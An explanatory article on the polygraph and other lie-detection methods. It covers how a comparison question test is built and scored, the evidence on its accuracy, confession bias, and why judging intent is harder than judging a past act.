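# Lie Detection and Its Limits in Verifying Human Intent

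## What is a lie detector, and what would it have to show to reveal intent?

A lie detector is an instrument or procedure that uses a person's body, brain, behaviour or choice of words to judge whether they are telling the truth. The best known is the polygraph, which records breathing, skin conductance (a measure of sweating), blood pressure and pulse while a person answers questions. Police use it on suspects, and security agencies, especially in the United States, use it on their own staff and job applicants. Other methods rely on brain scans, voices, eye movements or language.

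Governments want lie detectors both to find out who did something and to decide whom to trust with secrets, weapons or pathogens. The second task is far more demanding because it requires judging intent, meaning what a person or organisation plans to do and why.

### From a question to a judgement

In every method of lie detection, an examiner asks a question, the person reacts, an instrument or an observer measures the reaction, and the examiner uses the measurement to judge the person's state of mind. The standard scientific review of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote after a dispute over testing at US nuclear weapons laboratories. It sets out the usual theory, in which lying produces psychological arousal and that in turn produces bodily arousal. The polygraph records the bodily arousal, and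 a scoring system converts the record into a verdict, which can be no more reliable than the least reliable of these steps.

The inference from a bodily reaction to a lie is the weakest step, because no known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie. Fear of discovery can quicken the pulse, but so can anger at the question, fear of a false accusation, or a bad memory the question stirs. The National Research Council imagines an examiner asking a weapons scientist "Have you committed espionage?" and, for comparison, whether the scientist has ever taken something that belonged to someone else. An innocent scientist may well react more strongly to the espionage question because it is more threatening.

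In an old experiment, a person picks one card from a set and then answers questions about all of them. If the person denies having picked any card, the only lie is about the chosen card, and the body reacts differently to that card. The body also reacts differently to the chosen card when the person claims to have picked every card, even though that is now the only true answer. The reaction depends on what matters to the person, and lying is only one of the things that can make a card matter.

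A lie detector has to measure something that tends to accompany lying. The traditional choice is fear or stress, which the usual polygraph test depends on. Another is mental effort, because a liar has to invent a story, hold back the true one and remember which is which, although Miah, Anika and colleagues note in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that rehearsal reduces this effort. A third is recognition. People orient towards anything that matters to them, such as their own name spoken across a noisy party, and a test can look for the same response when a suspect encounters a detail of the crime. Other methods study wording instead of bodily responses, on the theory that invented accounts contain less detail and more contradictions.

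These by-products of lying can have opposite effects on behavior. A nervous liar may fidget, while a liar who knows that fidgeting looks bad may sit unnaturally still. *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* cites research in which people moved their legs more when lying and other research in which they moved them less.

Doubts about the first link are as old as the instrument. In the mid-1890s the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso measured the flow of blood into suspects' hands, and in 1914 Vittorio Benussi reported that breathing changed after a lie. William Marston, a graduate student at Harvard, began work on blood pressure in 1915 and two years later offered the method to the US government for catching spies. According to the National Research Council's account from its own archives, John Shepard, who chaired the review of that offer, objected that many other circumstances would produce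 the same reactions. In 1921 John Larson, a police psychologist in Berkeley, California, built a machine that recorded pulse and breathing continuously. Leonarde Keeler made it portable in 1926 and later added a sensor for the skin's electrical resistance, which gave the polygraph essentially its modern form. Neither man claimed that the machine itself detected lies. According to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, Larson eventually described its use in many places as "nothing more than a psychological third degree", and Keeler compared reading a chart to medical diagnosis. Keeler still took it to the Oak Ridge nuclear facility in Tennessee in 1946 to test a contractor's 690 employees, in a programme that lasted until 1953.

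### Four things a test might aim at

Suppose a vial of a dangerous virus is missing from a laboratory freezer, and an examiner questions a worker who had access to it. The examiner might hope to learn four things.

Whether the worker took the vial is a question about a past act. The examiner can name the freezer and the day, and the answer is either true or false. Evidence outside the worker's head may also settle the matter, such as a door log, camera footage, or the vial itself in the boot of a car.

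A concealed information test checks whether a person recognises details that only someone involved would know. If an item has gone missing at work, the examiner might name five shelves, including the one it went missing from, and watch for the worker's strongest reaction. A worker who knows nothing has a one in five chance of reacting most to the right shelf and, by the National Research Council's calculation, about three chances in 10,000 of doing the equivalent on five such questions in a row. Few other methods let the examiner calculate the risk of a chance result beforehand. But the examiner needs details that have not leaked, and recognising them does not prove guilt, since the colleague who discovered the loss would also know the shelf.

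Suppose the worker admits taking the vial and explains that it was for an unapproved but harmless experiment. A door log can't show whether that is true, because the answer depends on what the worker intends to do with the vial. Plans can be vague, depend on a buyer turning up, or change by next week. Messages and purchases may reveal a plan, but a person can have one without having acted on it yet. The examiner also has less to ask about, because the details that would make a question specific (the place, the date, the accomplice) are what the examiner is trying to discover.

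Even a perfect reading of the worker's mind today would not be enough to predict what the worker will do. People abandon bad plans, and a worker who sincerely means to follow the rules may form such a plan two years later, when faced with debts and a tempting offer.

Agencies nevertheless make this last inference whenever they use a polygraph to decide whom to hire. The National Research Council points out that this use of the test amounts to predicting how someone will behave in the job, often from a different kind of behaviour, such as predicting the disclosure of secrets from past drug use. Its committee found no explicit theory connecting the two and no appropriate evidence for one. Nor did it know of any study that compared recruits' polygraph scores with their later security violations. An agency could do such a study on the people it hired, since their scores vary, but not on the applicants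 it rejected, since they never held the job.

### One event, or anything at all

The questioning about the vial is a specific-event test, meaning it concerns one known incident. Screening means asking general questions of many people, none of them suspected of a known act. This difference changes what an answer means. The National Research Council observes that asking people whether they took a particular file home yesterday involves little ambiguity. But if the question is whether they have *ever* revealed classified information to someone unauthorised, a conscientious employee may react because of a trivial lapse that a careless colleague has long forgotten.

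General questions also make it hard to find out whether a test works. Researchers can score a lie detector only against ground truth, meaning what they know independently of the test. In a theft, a recovered vial may provide it. In screening, the people running the test may not agree on what they are looking for. The US Department of Energy, which screened staff for espionage and sabotage, told the committee that 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested showed significant reactions, and that examiners cleared all 85 after the employees admitted minor infractions. Some programme representatives took this as proof of high accuracy, since every positive result had led to an admission. But agency officials had also said that the programme was meant to find serious breaches. By that definition, all 85 results were false alarms, assuming none of the employees was hiding something worse.

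The admissions prove little. The committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some small breach, so the same pressure might have produced similar confessions from employees who passed. Intentions are even harder to verify. If the worker with the vial never harms anyone, the plan may have been innocent, or the worker may have abandoned it or may still be waiting to carry it out.

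### Counting hits and errors

When the truth is known, a small table is enough to define the terms researchers use. The table below shows invented results for 200 laboratory workers who all deny taking a vial, 40 of whom are lying.

| Test result | Lying | Truthful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as deceptive | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Passed as truthful | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

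Sensitivity is the share of deceptive people whom the test flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people whom the test flags, here 24 of 160, or 15%. The base rate is the share of everyone tested who is deceptive, here 40 of 200, or 20%.

The test is right about 166 of 200 people, or 83%, but passing everybody without testing would be right about 160, or 80%. The percentage correct can therefore make a test look much better than it is. The chance that a flagged worker lied is 56% (30 of 54), not the 75% sensitivity, and it would fall with a lower base rate of lying even if the test stayed the same.

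Sensitivity and the false positive rate move together, because a polygraph examination produces a score and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as failing. The National Research Council illustrates this with a single hypothetical test at three settings:

| Threshold | Deceptive people caught | Truthful people wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 50% | 12% |
| Balanced | 72.5% | 27.5% |
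| Suspicious | 88% | 50% |

Researchers compare tests across all possible thresholds by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate and measuring the area under the curve, called the accuracy index. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect test, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive person scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one. The test in the table has an index of 0.8 but is right about only 72.5% of people at its balanced threshold, so the index is not the percentage of correct verdicts. Choosing a threshold means deciding whether it is worse to miss a thief or to wrongly accuse a colleague. That is a policy decision, but the committee found little awareness of this idea among the government agencies it spoke to.

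### What people manage without instruments

A lie detector has to improve on unaided judgement, which is only slightly better than guessing. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths with no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would normally give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies (their sensitivity) and mistook 39% of the truths for lies (their false positive rate). These figures come from brief encounters with strangers, often over small lies, so they don't show how well a supervisor could judge an employee of ten years.

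The gap between truths and lies reflects a tendency to believe other people, which psychologists call truth bias. Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, explains it with his truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless something gives them reason to be suspicious. This is sensible in everyday life, since most statements are true. The bias works like a lenient threshold for belief, and according to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, it changes the direction of people's errors without making them more accurate overall.

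A newer experiment shows the same pattern. In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues, 2026), 246 people each judged eight short accounts of an unpleasant experience, half of them made up. They identified 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones, slightly under half overall. Whether they watched a video, listened to a recording or read a transcript made no significant difference. People may do badly partly because they look for the wrong signs. An earlier review cited in the paper found that nearly three quarters of 158 supposed cues to lying were unrelated to it. When the experiment's participants considered ten verbal cues that research does support, the group as a whole got only two right.

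## How does a polygraph examination work?

In the usual polygraph examination, called a comparison question test, an examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with their reactions to other uncomfortable questions. Suppose the laboratory worker who had access to the missing vial agrees to take one. The Counterintelligence Field Activity's *Federal Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Examiner Handbook* (2006), a manual for US federal examiners, describes the test in enough detail to follow the worker through it.

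### The sensors

The examiner fastens one tube around the examinee's chest and another around the abdomen to record breathing. Metal plates on two fingers pass a weak electrical signal across the skin to measure the skin's conductance. An inflated arm cuff tracks the pulse and changes in blood pressure. Some examiners add a fingertip sensor that shows when small blood vessels narrow. Federal examiners also use a movement sensor, when they have one, to detect deliberate movements meant to alter the recording.

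*The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (Bell, Raskin and colleagues, 1999) counts four changes as reactions: shallower or slower breathing, a rise in skin conductance, a rise in blood pressure, and weaker pulses at the fingertip. It does not count faster or deeper breathing. A skin reaction must begin at least half a second after the question starts, and any reaction must normally begin within five seconds of the answer. Federal examiners leave 20 to 25 seconds between questions, which gives the body time to settle.

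### The interview before the test

Each run of questions takes about five minutes, but the interview beforehand lasts from 30 minutes to two hours or more, according to the National Research Council. The examiner asks about the worker's health, explains the instrument and goes over every question on the test, so that the worker doesn't react to a surprise or a misunderstanding.

The examiner also tries to convince the worker that the instrument works. In the federal version of this demonstration, the worker writes down a number, say 7, and then answers "no" as the examiner asks about each number from 4 to 9. Afterwards the examiner points to the reaction at 7. The examiner already knew the number, and the National Research Council reports that in some versions the examiner learns it by a trick, such as a stacked deck of cards. The demonstration still serves a purpose, because a truthful person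 who trusts the machine worries less about being accused, while a liar who trusts it worries more.

### Relevant, neutral and comparison questions

Relevant questions are about the matter at issue, such as "Did you take that vial?" In *Test Question Construction* (2011), the National Center for Credibility Assessment, the US government's polygraph school, advises trainees to name a physical act in plain terms and avoid loaded words such as "murder".

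The school also warns trainees against asking about intent, with questions such as "Did you intend to hurt that child?" Intentions can change during a crime. A burglar who breaks in to steal and then attacks someone inside can answer with the less serious intention in mind. An examiner who follows this advice will ask the worker about taking the vial but not about what it was for.

Neutral questions, which the manuals call irrelevant, have obvious answers ("Are the lights on in this room?") and let the person being tested settle. Early polygraph tests compared relevant questions directly with neutral ones. This was a problem because truthful people also react more to an accusation than to a question about the lights. According to *Question Formulation* (2009), by 1939 the psychologist Walter Summers was pairing relevant questions with "emotional standards" such as "Were you ever arrested?"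 In the 1940s, Fred Inbau and John Reid introduced a comparison question that most people would probably answer with a lie.

A modern question of this type, called a probable-lie question, might be "Before this year, did you ever take something from someone who trusted you?" For most people the true answer is yes, but the interview pushes them to say no. The examiner presents the worker's past honesty as just as important as the vial, and never explains that the two sets of questions have different purposes. If the worker admits to pocketing a friend's pen, the examiner adds "Other than what you told me" to the start of the question, and the worker can deny taking anything else. The words "before this year" exclude the vial. Without them, a worker who stole it would be lying about the vial in answer to both kinds of question.

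The federal format for a single incident has ten questions. Applied to the vial, it might look like this:

| | Question | Kind |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Are the lights on in this room? | Neutral |
| 2 | Regarding that vial, do you intend to answer truthfully? | Introductory, not scored |
| 3 | Do you believe I will ask only the questions we reviewed? | Check for other worries, not scored |
| 4 | Before this year, did you ever take something from someone who trusted you? | Comparison |
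| 5 | Did you take that vial? | Relevant |
| 6 | Before you came to work here, did you ever take something that wasn't yours? | Comparison |
| 7 | Did you take that vial from the freezer? | Relevant |
| 8 | Are you afraid I will ask about something else? | Check for other worries, not scored |
| 9 | Before this year, did you ever take anything from an employer? | Comparison |
| 10 | Do you know where that vial is now? | Relevant |

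The examiner includes the second question because even an innocent person may react to the first mention of the vial. The examiner normally goes through the list three times, adding a fourth or fifth run if the result is unclear, but never more than five in total.

The theory predicts that a worker who took the vial will react more strongly to questions 5, 7 and 10 than to the comparison questions. It predicts the opposite for a worker who is telling the truth about the vial, because that worker is more worried about the comparison questions.

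In a directed-lie test, the examiner tells the worker to lie on the comparison questions. The worker first admits to something trivial, such as a minor traffic violation, and then denies it during the test. Honts and Gordon (1998) explain that researchers wanted a comparison question they could use repeatedly with the same person. The method also depends less on the examiner's skill than one in which the examiner has to steer the person into a lie. In a mock-crime experiment with 250 paid participants, *The comparison question polygraph test* (2015) found no clear difference in accuracy between the two methods, and recommended the directed lie because it is easier to standardise.

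### From chart to verdict

To score the recording, or chart, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question on each sensor. Each comparison gets a score from −3 to +3, which is positive if the comparison question produced the larger reaction and negative if the relevant question did. For skin conductance, the Utah rules give one point if the larger reaction is twice the size of the smaller one, two points if it is three times the size, and three points if it is four times the size and also the largest on a stable chart.

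Say that when the worker first denies taking the vial, skin conductance rises a third as much as it did on the comparison question (+2). Blood pressure also rises less (+1), and breathing looks the same for both (0). The sum, +3, goes in the first cell of this invented score sheet:

| Run | Took the vial? | Took it from the freezer? | Knows where it is? | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | +3 | +1 | 0 | +4 |
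| Second | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Third | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +6 | +3 | −1 | +8 |

Under the Utah rules for a single issue, a total of +6 or more means truthful, −6 or less means deceptive, and anything between is inconclusive. The worker passes with +8. The 2006 federal rules also required +6 to pass, but with at least +1 on every relevant question, so the −1 in the third column leaves the worker without a verdict. To fail under those rules, a person needed a total of −6 or less, or −3 or less on any one question. The two sets of rules can therefore disagree about the same scores:

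| Scores on the three questions | Total | Utah verdict | Federal verdict |
|---|---:|---|---|
| +4, +3, +2 | +9 | Truthful | Truthful |
| +6, +3, −1 | +8 | Truthful | No opinion |
| +2, +1, −1 | +2 | Inconclusive | No opinion |
| −1, 0, −3 | −4 | Inconclusive | Deceptive |
| −4, −3, −2 | −9 | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Real totals vary widely. *Reference Distributions for CQTs* (2015) gives an average Utah total of −10 for guilty people and +9 for innocent people, with standard deviations of 7 and 8. A guilty person one standard deviation above the guilty average would score −3, which is inconclusive.

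Skin conductance has the most influence on the result. When Bell and colleagues examined the charts of 50 people in a mock-theft experiment, more than 70% of the breathing scores were zero, compared with about half of the scores for skin conductance and blood pressure. Skin conductance was the only measure that was scored as high as three points.

Nelson, Handler and colleagues (2011), in *Using the Empirical Scoring System*, proposed a simpler scoring method. Examiners record only which reaction was larger, double the skin conductance score, and usually use totals of +2 and −4 as cut-offs. The paper also shows that results depend heavily on the decision rule. More than half of truthful people score zero or below on at least one question. When traditional rules were applied to scores from 732 confirmed cases, 59% of truthful people received no verdict. Checking the total first reduced that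 share to 9%, but it also raised the share of deceptive people who passed from under 1% to about 8%.

Trained scorers usually agree with one another. In the Utah laboratory's experiments, when two scorers both reached a verdict, their verdicts matched more than 95% of the time. This shows only that they apply the rules in the same way, since two scorers can agree on a wrong verdict.

### After a failed test

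If the worker reacts strongly to a relevant question, the examiner usually says that the worker seems to be having a problem with it and asks why. If the worker misunderstood the question, the examiner explains it and records another chart. The examiner may instead become more confrontational and press for an admission.

In the federal screening test for espionage and sabotage, a person who can't explain a reaction may take the same test again, then a test in a different format, and then one on the single question that caused the most trouble. If the reaction persists and the person makes no significant admission, the examiner stops and reports the results to security officials.

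Any admission comes from the interrogation and, as in the Department of Energy's screening, doesn't prove the chart was right. The questioning may also affect the charts that follow. The National Research Council compares this to the rise in blood pressure that some patients have just from being at the doctor's. A worker who has just heard there is a problem with the vial question has a new reason to react to it.

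### What computers add

Scoring software removes parts of the chart spoiled by coughs or movements, measures the reactions, and combines the measurements statistically to estimate whether the person is lying. PolyScore, from Johns Hopkins University, is a well-known example. A program applies the same rules to everyone, and its scoring isn't affected by fatigue or dislike of an examinee.

Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, trained a neural network to score polygraph tests. At South Korea's National Forensic Service, some volunteers cleaned an office and stole a ring from a desk, while others only cleaned. All of them denied the theft in a Utah-style test, and those who convinced the examiner earned more money. After discarding recordings with too much movement, the researchers had 78 complete tests, each with nine pairs of relevant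 and comparison questions, or 702 pairs in all. The network estimated the probability of deception for each pair. The researchers added each test's nine probabilities and rescaled the Utah cut-offs, so a total above 6 meant deceptive and one below 3 meant truthful.

| Scorer | 42 deceptive tests: correct / wrong / inconclusive | 36 truthful tests: correct / wrong / inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| PolyScore | 17 / 6 / 19 | 15 / 5 / 16 |
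| OSS-3, an older scoring program | 24 / 18 / 0 | 28 / 7 / 1 |
| Neural network | 41 / 0 / 1 | 36 / 0 / 0 |

These results probably overstate the network's accuracy. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every part. They describe dividing up the 702 question pairs, but don't report keeping each person's nine pairs together. If some of a person's pairs were in the training data and others in the test data, the network could have learned to recognise that person's pulse or breathing instead of signs of lying. The researchers also tried five network designs and chose the one that did best on these data. The older programs weren't trained on data from these volunteers or from the newly built instrument. In its review of earlier software, the National Research Council had warned about using too many variables with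 too few examinations. A test on new people, preferably suspects in real cases, would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Why might a truthful person fail?

Better scoring doesn't help if truthful people react more strongly to the accusation than to the comparison questions. The test offers some protection against ordinary nerves, because a person who is anxious throughout will react to both kinds of question, and comparing them cancels out much of the anxiety. The comparison can't cancel out a fear that only the relevant questions cause, such as an innocent weapons scientist's fear of a question about espionage, so a truthful person may fail.

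Examiners reply that a well-chosen comparison question prevents this. According to the theory they rely on, called psychological set, people pay most attention to whatever most threatens their immediate well-being. A truthful worker is sure of the answer about the vial but can't be sure about a question that covers half a lifetime, and the interview has made both subjects seem equally important. After the first run, a federal examiner may also move the comparison question that drew the strongest reaction next to the relevant question that drew the strongest reaction, which makes the comparison more favourable to a truthful person.

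This may well work for many people, but the chart can't show whether it worked for a particular person. A guilty worker will tend to react more to the relevant questions, but so will an innocent worker who isn't worried by the comparison questions. A scientist who has read about the method could easily be such a person. The reply is also harder to apply to directed lies, because someone told to lie has no reason to fear being caught. And a guilty worker with a worse secret from an earlier job might react more to the comparison questions and pass.

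Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, repeat the National Research Council's criticism that the test is not based on a validated theory of deception. They say the assumption that lying causes more bodily arousal than telling the truth is unsubstantiated. Supporters can still argue that the test works in practice, a claim that accuracy studies can assess.

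### When nobody knows what counts as a lie

The vial test depends on a contrast between a precise question, whose answer the worker knows, and vague questions, whose answers a truthful worker doesn't know. Screening weakens that contrast. In the federal manual, one sample relevant question for screening is "Have you provided classified information to an unauthorized person?" A sample comparison question is whether the person has ever "talked around" classified information on the telephone, meaning referred to it indirectly.

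An employee asked about providing classified information may remember hinting at some on a call with a former colleague. The employee may not know whether the hints count, and so whether "no" is a lie. The examiner doesn't know either, having no particular disclosure in mind, so a strong reaction could mean espionage or just doubt about that call.

The examiner can use the interview to agree with the examinee on what the words mean, but can't go through every conversation in a career. The National Research Council reports that some analysts therefore argue that general relevant questions are too similar to comparison questions, and that telling truth from deception is inherently harder in screening. The federal rules are also more cautious about screening, where a failed test is called a "significant response" instead of "deception indicated", the verdict for failing a test about a specific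 incident.

The federal espionage and sabotage test uses directed lies, which clearly separate the two kinds of question. But to pass, an honest employee has to react more strongly when falsely denying a traffic violation on the examiner's instructions than when answering a question about spying. Bell and colleagues caution that researchers have not validated the Utah scoring system for screening job applicants or for periodic tests of employees with access to sensitive information.

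## How accurate is the polygraph about a specific event?

When an examiner asks about a known event such as a theft, the polygraph does much better than guessing but still makes many mistakes. Researchers have argued for decades about how many it makes in real investigations, where they seldom learn the truth independently of the test.

### What the 2003 review found

The National Research Council committee found 194 studies of polygraph testing and could use only 57 of them to measure accuracy. Among other things, a study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish who was guilty independently of the test, and keep that information from whoever scored the charts. The committee counted 3,681 examinations in these studies, 3,099 in laboratories and 582 in real investigations. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime and others don't, so the experimenters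 know who is lying.

The laboratory studies had a median accuracy index of 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. For comparison question tests alone, the median was 0.85. The seven data sets from real investigations ranged from 0.71 to almost 1.0, with a median of 0.89. Because there were so few, the committee couldn't statistically distinguish their median from the laboratory median.

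If the scores of liars and truthful people form two bell curves of equal width, a test with an index of 0.86 correctly classifies roughly 78% of people at a balanced threshold. An index of 0.81 corresponds to 73%, and 0.91 to 83%. Even experts confuse the index with the percentage of correct verdicts. *The Polygraph*, a debate recently recorded by the British security research centre CREST, featured the psychiatrist Don Grubin, who helped introduce polygraph testing of sex offenders in the UK, and the psychologist Aldert Vrij, a critic of it. Both described the committee's finding as 80–90% accuracy.

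Accuracy also varied widely around the median. In studies where the test wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, it correctly flagged between 43% and 100% of deceptive people. The National Research Council could not explain these differences by the studies' size, quality or funding. Accuracy was no higher in newer studies than in older ones, and if anything slightly lower.

### Why accuracy may be lower in practice

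The committee concluded that even the range from 0.81 to 0.91 most likely overstates accuracy in real investigations. It drew on experience with medical tests, which are seldom as accurate in ordinary use as in their first trials. Developers have expert technicians try a new test on people who clearly have or don't have the disease. Ordinary clinics then use it on patients with milder cases or several illnesses.

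Laboratory studies of the polygraph have similar advantages. A volunteer in a mock theft knows exactly what counts as guilt and usually takes the test straight away, on good equipment with a skilled examiner. A real suspect may take the test months after the event, remember it badly, or have played a part in it that the questions don't quite cover.

Higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy. A thief facing prison may react more strongly to the questions about the theft than a student facing the loss of $20, which would make the thief easier to catch. But an innocent suspect also faces prison, and may react to the same questions out of fear. The committee found only one laboratory study in which the result mattered to the volunteers' lives outside the room, and it was too small to settle the question.

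Real examiners also usually know something about the case before they begin. Vrij argues that an examiner who believes a suspect is guilty will put more stress on the relevant questions and so make a failed test more likely. Grubin replies that this is bad practice, which supervision can correct. The National Research Council found little research on the point. In one study, examiners' expectations changed how they scored charts that had previously been inconclusive, but not how they scored clear ones. Another study, of only 28 examinations, gave examiners expectations before the test and found no effect.

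There is also little evidence on whether the test is equally accurate for different groups. Three studies found that psychopaths were no harder to catch than other people. A study of 375 tests by trainee examiners found no reliable difference in accuracy between Black and white examinees. The paper also mentioned an earlier set of 1,141 training examinations in which truthful Black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white ones, but nobody had published a report on those data.

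Another concern is that most funding for polygraph research has come from agencies that use the polygraph. The committee heard allegations, which it didn't investigate, that some agencies had suppressed unwelcome findings and removed researchers from their posts. It found little difference in results when it roughly sorted the studies by funding source, but this comparison couldn't include studies that were never released.

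### The 2021 meta-analysis

The committee had decided against a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, because the studies differed too much. In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) took the opposite view and combined 138 data sets containing 11,053 decisions. About 43% of these data sets had appeared after the committee finished its search. The researchers deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected, to see whether accuracy depended on the setting, the participants or the reward for passing.

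Accuracy was measured as the correlation between the truth and the verdict. The truth is scored as −1 for a guilty person and +1 for an innocent one. The verdict is scored as −1 for deceptive, 0 for inconclusive and +1 for truthful. The correlation is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An inconclusive result lowers the correlation, but less than an error does.

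The average was 0.69. The following invented results would produce that figure:

| | Deceptive verdict (−1) | Inconclusive (0) | Truthful verdict (+1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 guilty people (−1) | 75 | 14 | 11 |
| 100 innocent people (+1) | 11 | 14 | 75 |

Multiplying each person's two numbers gives +1 for each of the 150 correct verdicts, −1 for each of the 22 errors and 0 for the rest. The average is 128 ÷ 200, or 0.64. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the verdicts, 0.93, gives the correlation of 0.69. The invented test gives a correct verdict for 75% of everyone who takes it, and for about 87% of those who get a verdict.

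Real studies near the middle of the range had similar results. In 11 of them, with 998 decisions, 86% of the verdicts were correct, excluding inconclusive results. Inconclusive results made up 10% of the results for guilty people and 18% for innocent people. Across the full set of studies, correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.99.

Honts and colleagues convert their average into an accuracy index of 0.91, at the top of the 2003 committee's middle range. But they argue against pooling such indexes across studies with different scoring thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

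Their most disputed finding concerns motivation. Critics had long argued that laboratory studies are little more than games and so can't show how the test works on frightened suspects. The meta-analysis found that accuracy rose with what people had at stake:

| Type of study | Average correlation |
|---|---:|
| Experiments with no reward for passing | 0.61 |
| Experiments with a reward | 0.66 |
| Real investigations | 0.76 |

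Honts and colleagues conclude that experiments give a useful but slightly low estimate of accuracy in real cases. But the difference between the two kinds of experiment was not statistically significant, so the evidence that motivation affects accuracy comes mostly from the gap between experiments and real investigations. These differ in many other ways, including how researchers establish who was guilty. If field studies tend to leave out the polygraph's mistakes, that would produce the same gap.

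Handler worked for Converus, a lie-detection company, and edited the polygraph profession's journal. Both Handler and Honts conduct polygraph examinations and testify about them in court. They disclosed these interests and published their data. Other researchers can use the data to check the calculations, but not to recover cases missing from the original studies.

### The case against

Some supporters put the polygraph's accuracy at 90% or more. Since 2012, the American Polygraph Association (2011) has required its members to use techniques with an average accuracy of at least 90% when a test about a specific event is meant to serve as evidence.

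Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reject such claims in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They accept that the comparison question test performs better than chance, but argue that its error rate is unknown, that research quality has barely improved since 2003, and that supporters have misrepresented the National Research Council's report as an endorsement. They think the report's main conclusions still stand.

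Honts and colleagues answer that the critics rely on speculation, while supporters have data. To the objection that nobody fully understands why the test works, they reply that doctors have prescribed aspirin since the late 1800s without a complete explanation of its effects. They add that without the polygraph, investigators would have to rely on their own judgement, which is right about 54% of the time.

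Vrij answers both arguments. If airports didn't know why their scanners worked, they couldn't tell which dangerous materials the scanners missed, and flying would be irresponsible. The 54% figure comes from untrained people judging a single statement, whereas some interview techniques reach 75% or higher. The comparison with aspirin is also weak because doctors can check whether a patient's fever has gone down, but in most field studies of the polygraph, researchers know who was lying only because somebody confessed.

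### How confessions can make a test look better than it is

Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a test that works no better than flipping a coin. Fifty fail, the police interrogate only those 50, and 10 confess. A researcher who later looks for cases confirmed by confession will find only those 10, all of whom failed the test, and calculate a sensitivity of 100%. The true figure is 50%, but the study leaves out the 50 guilty suspects who passed, because they were never interrogated and didn't confess.

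The same process can hide errors about innocent people. In 1991, Iacono described a thought experiment about 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. Each test result is again decided by a coin flip. The guilty suspect takes the test first in half of the cases, and if the first suspect fails, the police don't test the second. One in five guilty people who fail then confesses, and nobody else does.

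| First to take the test | What happens | Confessions | Tests with a known answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Guilty suspect (400 crimes) | 200 fail | 40 | 40 guilty, all correct |
| Innocent suspect (400 crimes) | 200 pass; the guilty suspect then takes the test, and 100 fail | 20 | 20 guilty and 20 innocent, all correct |

The police end up with 80 verified tests, all correct. The coin has also produced 600 wrong results, none of which is discovered.

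The bias arises even when the test has some value and some guilty people who pass it confess. The National Research Council imagines 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test. If 30% of those who fail confess, against 10% of those who pass, researchers will have 60 verified failures and 10 verified passes. The test will appear to catch 86% of guilty people when it catches 67%. If it actually caught 80%, it would appear to catch 92%.

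If *s* is the true sensitivity and guilty people who fail are *k* times as likely to confess as those who pass, the apparent sensitivity is *ks* ÷ (*ks* + 1 − *s*). When *k* is 1, there is no bias. As *k* grows, the apparent sensitivity approaches 100%, whatever the true sensitivity is.

In the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019), Honts and Thurber criticized the thought experiment. Many real cases have more than two suspects, or only one, and in their experience the police usually test every suspect. Guilty people who pass may confess later, when new evidence turns up or a prosecutor offers a deal. Evidence other than a confession can also settle a case. All of these factors would reduce the bias.

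They also object that the confession rate of one in five is arbitrary, since in one US military programme more than 90% of failed tests led to relevant admissions. But a higher rate doesn't by itself remove the bias. If 45 of the 50 guilty suspects who fail the coin flip confess, the coin flip will still look correct in all 45 verified cases. The size of the bias depends on how much more likely people are to confess after failing than after passing.

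Honts and Thurber also look for evidence in wrongful convictions. If the polygraph were no better than chance, about half of the innocent people who took it before being convicted should have failed. A review of 215 exonerations that involved polygraph tests found 44 in which the innocent person had passed before trial and 23 in which they had failed. This suggests that the polygraph does better than chance, but the evidence is not very strong, because a lawyer trying to free a client has more reason to mention a passed test than a failed one. Even at face value, the figures mean that about a third of these innocent people failed.

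Laboratory studies are better evidence that the test beats chance, because experimenters know who is guilty without needing a confession. The thought experiment shows only that a field study could report high accuracy for a useless test. It is harder to work out how much the bias has raised the figures from real investigations. In 2019 Honts and Thurber argued that if confessions inflated field results, accuracy should be much higher in field studies than in experiments, and that no such difference existed. But two years later, their meta-analysis with Handler found a correlation of 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. Real stakes or confessions might explain the gap.

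### Studies that try to get around the problem

*Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) compared guilty people who confessed with guilty people whom investigators caught by other means. The cases came from US Army criminal investigators, who had carried out 3,349 polygraph examinations in about two years. Of the people tested, 1,146 had confessed. For the comparison group, the researchers looked for cases with other proof, such as surveillance tapes, urine tests or stolen property that a suspect had hidden. They measured the charts automatically so that a scorer's expectations couldn't affect the results. If confessors were just the people whose lies showed up most clearly, their scores should have indicated deception more strongly, but the researchers found no difference between the groups.

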